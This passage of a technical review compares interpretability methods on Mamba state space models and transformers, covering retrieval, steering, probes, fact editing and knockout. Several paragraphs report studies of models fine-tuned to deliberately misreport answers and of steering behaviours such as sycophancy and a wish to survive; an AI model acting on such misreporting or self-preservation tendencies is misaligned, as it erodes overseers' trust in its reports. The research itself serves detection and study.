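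Removing the specialists also stopped both Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B from finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. Success fell from 30 of 30 trials to none, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Removing an equal number of other heads with large gate signals left retrieval intact in Mamba-2, but the same control in Mamba-1 reduced success to zero. Retrieval in Mamba-1 therefore also depends on channels other than the specialists, even though Jiang and Zhang consider the specialists a good guide to the causal components in that model.

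### Why retrieval breaks in Mamba

Mamba's small state, the usual explanation for its poor recall, may not be the only cause. Waleffe and colleagues gave Mamba the name before the phonebook, so it had to store only one phone number. If state size were the problem, accuracy should have improved greatly. It did improve, but it still fell well before the phonebook reached 4,096 tokens.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated this failure in NVIDIA's 8B Mamba-2 and the 7.3B Codestral-Mamba. They put the name first and compared each ordinary phonebook with a version that had the word "target" in front of the correct entry. Adding that word more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The state is the same size in both versions, so the difference must come from how the model uses it.

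To test whether the model had failed to store the answer or failed to read it out, they next replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the recurrent state, which has 1,048,576 numbers per layer. The probes identified the correct profession more accurately, and at earlier layers, when the entry had the flag. The difference therefore arises at least partly when the model stores the entry. In the flagged version, the step size at the target's digits also stood out more clearly from the step size at other digits.

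To test whether the step size causes the difference, Yarden and colleagues ran both versions and swapped only the step sizes at the target's ten digits:

1. With step sizes from the flagged run, accuracy on the ordinary phonebook rose almost to the flagged level.
2. With step sizes from the ordinary run, accuracy on the flagged phonebook fell to the ordinary level.
3. When they multiplied the ordinary step sizes by a constant instead, a large enough factor brought accuracy close to 100%, and a small enough one brought it close to zero.

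The swap is the strongest evidence because it works in both directions and uses values the model itself produces. Multiplying the step sizes is less informative about normal retrieval. It requires knowing where the answer is, and it might make one number so dominant in the state that the model would repeat it whatever the question.

Each layer computes its step sizes from the current token's representation, so the model can't set better ones by itself until that representation indicates that the token belongs to the requested entry. A linear probe could detect this after one or two layers with the flag, but without it the probe's performance took nearly 10 of the NVIDIA model's 56 layers to level off. The step sizes took roughly another 10 layers to reflect the information fully.

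By then it is partly too late, because some early and middle layers store the phone number before their step sizes distinguish it from the others. Yarden and colleagues replaced the step sizes in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, and most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. Replacing the whole representation gave a similar pattern, so the other quantities computed from it, such as $B_t$ and $C_t$, are probably less important here.

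This is a convincing case that state size isn't the only cause of Mamba's retrieval failures. Size may still matter, because accuracy declined with length even when the target had a flag, though more slowly. When the question comes after the phonebook, the model has to store every entry, so overlap between entries may well be the main problem. Yarden and colleagues also leave open whether the late signal comes from the architecture or from training that rarely rewards this kind of selection. Fine-tuning on phonebooks with the name first would help distinguish these explanations.

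### Testing claims of a shared mechanism

These results make it harder to show that a transformer and a Mamba retrieve information in the same way. Similar attention maps are weak evidence, because any linear recurrence can produce such a map. For example, a layer with a constant decay of 0.5 has a hidden attention matrix whose weights depend only on the distance between tokens. If a trained Mamba and a transformer both put most of their weight on recent tokens, their maps will look alike even if only one of them selects tokens by content. One could distinguish these cases by moving the relevant entry elsewhere in the text and checking whether the weight follows it.

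Similar ablation results also don't show which heads in one model correspond to which in another. When Jiang and Zhang removed the heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend strongly to the first token, the loss on the next eight tokens rose by 2.22 nats more than when they removed random heads. The figure for the specialists in Mamba-2 2.7B was close, at 1.84 nats, but another set of Mamba-2 heads would have given a similar match. Jiang and Zhang recommend finding a second set of heads by a different method and removing the heads unique to each set. A comparison between architectures would need this check in both models.

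It may be better to compare the models by when they select information. A transformer can store the whole phonebook and select an entry when the question arrives, while Mamba has to do much of the selection as it reads. To test this, researchers could give a model one name before the phonebook and then ask about another. If the model has already favoured the first name's entry in memory, it should answer less accurately than when no name comes first. A transformer's accuracy should drop only a little, because the other entry's keys and values are still in its cache.

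## Whether transformer interpretability methods work on state space models

Researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers. A method that works on Mamba without changes relies only on properties the two architectures share, while any part that researchers have to rebuild depended on something Mamba lacks. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

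| Method | What it reads or changes | What it needs in Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SAE, tuned lens | residual stream | no change |
| Steering vector | residual stream | no change |
| Patching by token and layer | residual stream | no change |
| Patching by component | attention and MLP outputs | other components to patch |
| Rank-one editing of facts | an MLP weight matrix | another matrix to edit |
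| Attention knockout | the attention weight between two tokens | a substitute for attention weights |

### Steering, the tuned lens and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They tested steering and the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, the two recurrent language models that Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia. They tested probes on Mamba but not on RWKV.

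Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal, sycophancy and a wish to survive. For each behaviour $z$, they averaged the activations at the answer letter over answers that showed the behaviour and over answers that did not, and took the difference:

$$v^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\big[r^{(l)} \mid z\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r^{(l)} \mid \neg z\big]$$

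They then multiplied this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the residual stream. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. It hardly affected sycophancy in either model. Among larger models, steering often affected the transformer Llama-2-7B more strongly than RWKV-7B, but also more erratically.

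These numbers show that steering works on recurrent models, but not that transformers are easier to steer. Paulo and colleagues did not rescale their vectors, so the same multiplier can push one model much harder than another. They also reported the best layer for each multiplier, which lets noise inflate the effect, especially in a model with many layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, suggest a fairer comparison. They set each vector's strength so that it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount, then measure its effect on the target behaviour.

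The second method, the tuned lens, turns an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token. Its simpler predecessor, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the activation. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and a constant shift that researchers train for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(r) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l r + b_l)$$

In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. But Mamba's early layers mostly predicted the current token instead of the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to embed and predict tokens. An early activation is still close to the current token's embedding, so this matrix gives that token a high score.

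Mamba's tuned lens was also less accurate than Pythia's at the same relative depth, for every model size tested. The paper suggests that the shared matrix may be the cause here too, though the lens's trained map should be able to correct for some of its effect. If so, recurrence does not cause the difference, and a Mamba trained with separate matrices would not show it.

The third method was probing for knowledge that a model had learned to misreport. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions whose prompts mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions whose prompts mentioned Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score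 0.5.

| Probe | Mamba-2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The paper's summary table gives 0.52 for the transformer's answer pairs, but the eleven scores in its appendix average 0.71. Since 0.52 is the score for the last task alone, the summary figure is probably a copying error.

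Probes could therefore recover the right answer in both architectures when the model gave a wrong one. Mamba had a small lead, but for probes based on the difference between class means, nearly all of it comes from one set of science questions, on which Mamba scored 0.91 and BTLM 0.67. Without that task, Mamba averages 0.770 and BTLM 0.764, so the lead is not good evidence that Mamba's knowledge is easier to read. In both models, probes were at chance on squaring numbers, although the models themselves did fairly well on Alice's hard squaring questions.

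A related test used the probe outputs from all layers to detect when a model was answering as Bob. Here the transformer did slightly better with every type of probe.

### Steering the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information about earlier tokens passes through a compressed state. They tested this with state steering, which applies the same subtraction to recurrent states and adds the result to the state. It worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering the residual stream alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds less.

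One addition to the state can influence many later tokens. When Paulo and colleagues added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state just before its response, the model told a story in French about a dog. In Mamba, if the layer's later inputs stayed the same, the added vector would fade like any earlier input to the state. If the state is multiplied by 0.99 at each token, 37% of the vector remains after 100 tokens, but if it is multiplied by 0.9, almost none remains. The effect can still outlast the vector, because a model that has written two sentences in French will probably write a third in French. Removing the vector from the state after the first sentence would show how much of the later French depends on it. Paulo and colleagues give sample stories but no success rate for this experiment, so we don't know how reliable it is.

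### Locating and editing facts

Earlier studies found that transformers recall facts much as in the Colosseum example. In those studies, early and middle MLPs added facts about the subject at its last token, and later attention layers moved the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for this pattern in Mamba-2.8B and compared it with Pythia-2.8B. They patched activations from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another, using 400 facts. If $p$ is the probability of the first subject's answer in its own prompt, $p^*$ its probability in the other prompt and $p^*_{\text{patched}}$ its probability after the patch, the indirect effect is

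$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patched}} - p^*}{p - p^*}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the answer.

In Mamba's residual stream, patches at the subject's last token had a strong effect in the early and middle layers. Patches at the prompt's last token had little effect up to layer 46 of 64, after which the effect jumped to 1. Pythia had the same two regions, but they were less sharply divided.

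The individual components matched less well. The output of Mamba's short convolution and recurrence mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, as attention does in a transformer. But no part of the Mamba block corresponded to the transformer's MLPs, which matter at the subject and not at the end. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak. So patching the residual stream gives similar maps for the two models even though their components divide the computation differently.

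Sharma and colleagues tested which components the information passes through by restoring the subject's activation while blocking one component, holding its output at its value from the other prompt. Blocking the output matrix $W_o$ did the most damage, which they take as a sign of its importance. But blocking $W_o$ also blocks everything the recurrence and the gate produce, since it all passes through $W_o$, so this would probably do the most damage even if $W_o$ had no special role in storing facts.

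They next tried to change facts by editing weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the subject's last token. ROME uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for that key. The simplest such change is

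$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}, \qquad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

ROME uses a weighted rank-one update, which changes the outputs for other keys less than an unweighted one. In transformers, researchers apply it to the matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of three matrices in Mamba, using 2,000 facts. They scored whether each edit worked, whether it still worked when the prompt was reworded, and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

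| Matrix | What it produces | Where edits worked |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | input to the short convolution | middle layers; in early layers the edits often failed on reworded prompts |
| $W_g$ | input to the gate | early and middle layers, with sudden failures at some middle layers; worse after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ | the block's output | early and middle layers, with the best overall scores; worse after about layer 43 |

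A successful edit is weak evidence that the matrix originally stored the fact. $W_o$ writes directly to the residual stream, like the matrix ROME usually edits in a transformer. Since ROME has already found a vector that produces the new answer, editing $W_o$ can work at any layer where later layers still use the subject's activation. This would also explain why edits get worse after about layer 43, because patching shows that the subject's activation stops mattering around that depth. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers which found that the best places to edit are often not the ones patching identifies.

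"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" tested whether a linear map plus a constant could replace the computation that Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, use to get from a subject to an answer. The map and constant were estimated separately for each kind of fact, from five examples. This replacement gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it did poorly on kinds of fact with many possible answers.

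Sharma and colleagues speculate that reading text in order causes the shared pattern. A model can't recognise the whole subject until the end of its name, so that is a natural place to look up facts about the subject, whether or not the model uses attention.

### Blocking information between two tokens

Patching a token's activation affects all the information that later tokens receive from it. Attention knockout is more specific because it sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero over several layers, which shows whether the model needs that connection. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, so researchers have tried two substitutes.

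Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's input to the short convolution with an average input, over a window of ten layers. This cuts the token off from all later tokens at once. When they blocked the subject's tokens, the probability of the right answer fell most for windows in the earliest layers, where the model assembles the name, and again around layers 43 to 48, where the fact moves towards the end of the prompt.

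*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard et al., 2025) blocks the connection between a chosen pair of tokens by setting its weight $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero in nine consecutive layers. The weight comes from hidden attention, which rewrites Mamba's recurrence as weights between tokens. The paper tests Mamba, Mamba-2, FalconMamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models knew, and runs further tests on Llama 3 and Mistral.

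| Connection to the prompt's last token | Transformers | Mamba models |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject | important in the later middle layers | important in the later middle layers |
| From the words that state the relation | important in very early layers of GPT-2, then less so | important in later layers |
| From the first token | important in nearly all models | little effect |
| From the last token itself | little effect | important in Mamba and FalconMamba, but not in Mamba-2 |

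The first row supports Sharma and colleagues' account of how factual information moves through the model. The third row fits what we know about attention sinks, which transformers often place on the first token. Mamba and Mamba-2 differ in the last row, so some differences from transformers are not shared by all state space models.

The second row and a result from Sharma and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the relation words in Mamba's early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. They cut those words off from every later token, while Endy and colleagues cut only the words' direct connection to the last token. Information about the relation could first move to tokens in between and reach the last token several layers later.

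Endy and colleagues' knockout also misses some of a token's information, because the short convolution passes it to the next three tokens before the recurrence begins. They wrongly list the convolution among the operations that act on each token separately. Setting $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero removes $x_j$, but $x_{j+1}$, $x_{j+2}$ and $x_{j+3}$ still contain some information from token $j$. In the studies of copying, Mamba often picked up a name one token late, so the convolution may carry a lot of information. The knockout may therefore underestimate how much Mamba depends on the end of the subject. Sharma and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it acts before the convolution, but it cannot isolate a single connection.

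Endy and colleagues got their strangest result when they cut the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of Mamba. The probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain why. Cutting the connection may make the model more confident in whichever answer it already ranks first. The test used 672 facts, all of which the models got right, so the top-ranked answer was always correct. Repeating the test on facts that Mamba gets wrong would show whether cutting the connection improves recall or only confidence.

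Endy and colleagues also tested which parts of the recurrence carry information about the subject. They ranked each layer's channels by how slowly their state decays, then blocked either the slowest third or the fastest third. They call these channels "features", but they are parts of the architecture, not directions found by an SAE. Blocking the slowest third had about the same effect as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fastest third had almost none.

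Much of this follows from the definition. If a channel's decay factor is $\bar A$ for a step size of 1, the share of a signal that remains after several tokens is $\bar A$ raised to the sum of their step sizes. For a sum of 2, a channel with $\bar A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of the signal, while one with $\bar A = 0.05$ keeps only 0.25%, which leaves almost nothing to block. Still, the result confirms that the learned decay rates help identify which channels carry information over a distance. Transformer weights contain no comparable indicator.

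### Amplifying a suspected bottleneck

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* proposes a kind of steering that strengthens existing activations instead of adding a vector. For Mamba-130M, the procedure was:

1. Decompose each layer's weights and look for a peak in entropy. The peak was at layer 20 of 24, which the paper calls a bottleneck.
2. Find "subspaces" in that layer whose values vary strongly across inputs. These appear to be single coordinates, and 668 of the 768 qualified.
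3. Set each one to zero and measure the change in next-token accuracy. Multiply the 435 whose removal cost more than 2% by five, and the 155 whose removal made little difference by two.

The paper describes the bottleneck as a small number of dominant subspaces, but the procedure amplifies 590 of 768 coordinates, or 77% of them.

It reports an average improvement of 8.27% across several state space models and six benchmarks, using settings tuned only on the Pile. On RULER, a test of long-context recall, Mamba-130M's average score rose from 72.6% to 78.3%, and Mamba-2.8B's rose from 85.1% to 86.8%.

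Other figures in the paper make these gains hard to trust. For Mamba, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, and an average can't exceed the maximum if both use the same scale. The 17.5% is for IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but another table lists 72.5% on IFEval both with and without steering. Next-token accuracy on the Pile rose only from 47.0% to 48.5%.

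The explanation that layer 20 lacked capacity is also doubtful. Setting all of the layer's input-sensitive coordinates to zero at once raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. If removing these coordinates helps more than amplifying them, the gains from amplification are weak evidence for that explanation.

The paper also compares the circuits of Mamba and a transformer. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78, a functional similarity of 0.23 and an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57, and claims that only 5% of features can transfer. It gives no formula, procedure or null baseline for these numbers, so we can't tell what a functional similarity of 0.23 measures or whether two transformers would score any higher. The transformer in the paper's other comparisons is GPT-2 small, which differs from Mamba in training data and tokenizer as well as architecture. The scores therefore can't show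 how far the two architectures correspond. Sound scores like these would be important, because they would mean that similar activations usually have different functions.

The paper's comparison of factual knowledge has similar problems. The paper reports that disturbing the selected subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 394.1%, while the transformer stayed fairly stable. That figure is for one of nine relations, the original network of a television show, and the average over all nine is about 198%. Transformers also have no step size, so the coordinates disturbed in GPT-2 cannot be equivalent to those selected in Mamba.

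### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

So far, researchers have applied transformer interpretability methods to Mamba by fitting them again on Mamba's activations. A harder test is to take something already fitted on one model, such as a trained probe, and use it on another without refitting it.

Suppose a linear map $M_{A\to B}$ and a constant $b$ predict model B's activations from model A's. A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the vector becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ needs the map in the other direction, because it has to give B's activation the score that A's would have received:

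$$w^\top r_A \approx w^\top\big(M_{B\to A}\,r_B + b'\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top r_B + \text{constant}$$

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, though 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering, so good probe transfer does not guarantee good steering transfer.

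Several studies have transferred directions between smaller and larger transformers from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, and vectors that change the response language from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found that steering a larger Gemma model worked better with mapped SAE feature activations than with mapped raw activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map only to the models' output matrices and used it to steer Llama-3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models.

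The map may not need to be very flexible. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word $w$ a vector at layer $l$ that measures how an activation there affects the model's tendency to produce the word:

$$v_w = J_l^\top u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the word's row in the output matrix, and $J_l$ is the average derivative of the final activations, at the same and later tokens, with respect to an activation at layer $l$. A rotation was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others. Across transformers from five families, the rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect an unrestricted linear map achieved.

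No published study appears to have transferred a probe, a steering vector or an SAE feature between a transformer and a pure state space model such as Mamba. One may exist, since Murphy and Brostow cite other preprints on activation transfer between architectures. Sadeghi and Becker may have come close by transferring probes between transformers and Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B, which Ognev and colleagues added to their shared dictionary, is a hybrid made mostly of linear attention blocks. If Qwen3.5-9B has the same design, it is also largely recurrent.

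There is reason to expect a steering vector to transfer to Mamba at least partly, since Gabriel and colleagues matched texts between Mamba and four transformers in one rotated space. But matching texts only requires the map to preserve large differences between activations, and a steering vector may depend on small ones. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B would again be a good pair for the experiment. Comparing the result with a transfer between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds would show how much of any loss comes from the change of architecture.

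This test could include Murphy and Brostow's word vectors. Their definition uses only derivatives of the residual stream, which researchers can compute in Mamba without finding an equivalent of an attention head.

### Hybrid models

In a hybrid, methods that use only the residual stream should work at every layer, but the results of methods that block information between tokens are harder to interpret. If a researcher cuts the attention connection from "Colosseum" to "of", the recurrent layers can still carry "Rome" between them. A small drop in accuracy could then mean that the model never used attention to carry the fact, or that it did but could also use the recurrent layers. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would have to block each route separately and then both together, using different tools for the attention and recurrent layers. Paulo and colleagues left hybrids out of their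 study, excluding StripedHyena-7B because it contains attention.

Another approach is to train hybrids with one part missing. *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model* (Koutsiaris, 2026) did this with a model that runs attention and a recurrent branch side by side. Perplexity was 231 and 240 for two versions of the full hybrid, 239 with only the recurrent branch, and 315 with only attention. Koutsiaris trained each version once, and the versions differed in parameter count, so the results apply only to this design.

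Removing a branch before training also tests something different from removing it afterwards. The recurrent-only model could learn during training to work without attention. The trained hybrid's recurrent layers may depend heavily on attention, and only an intervention on that hybrid can show whether they do.
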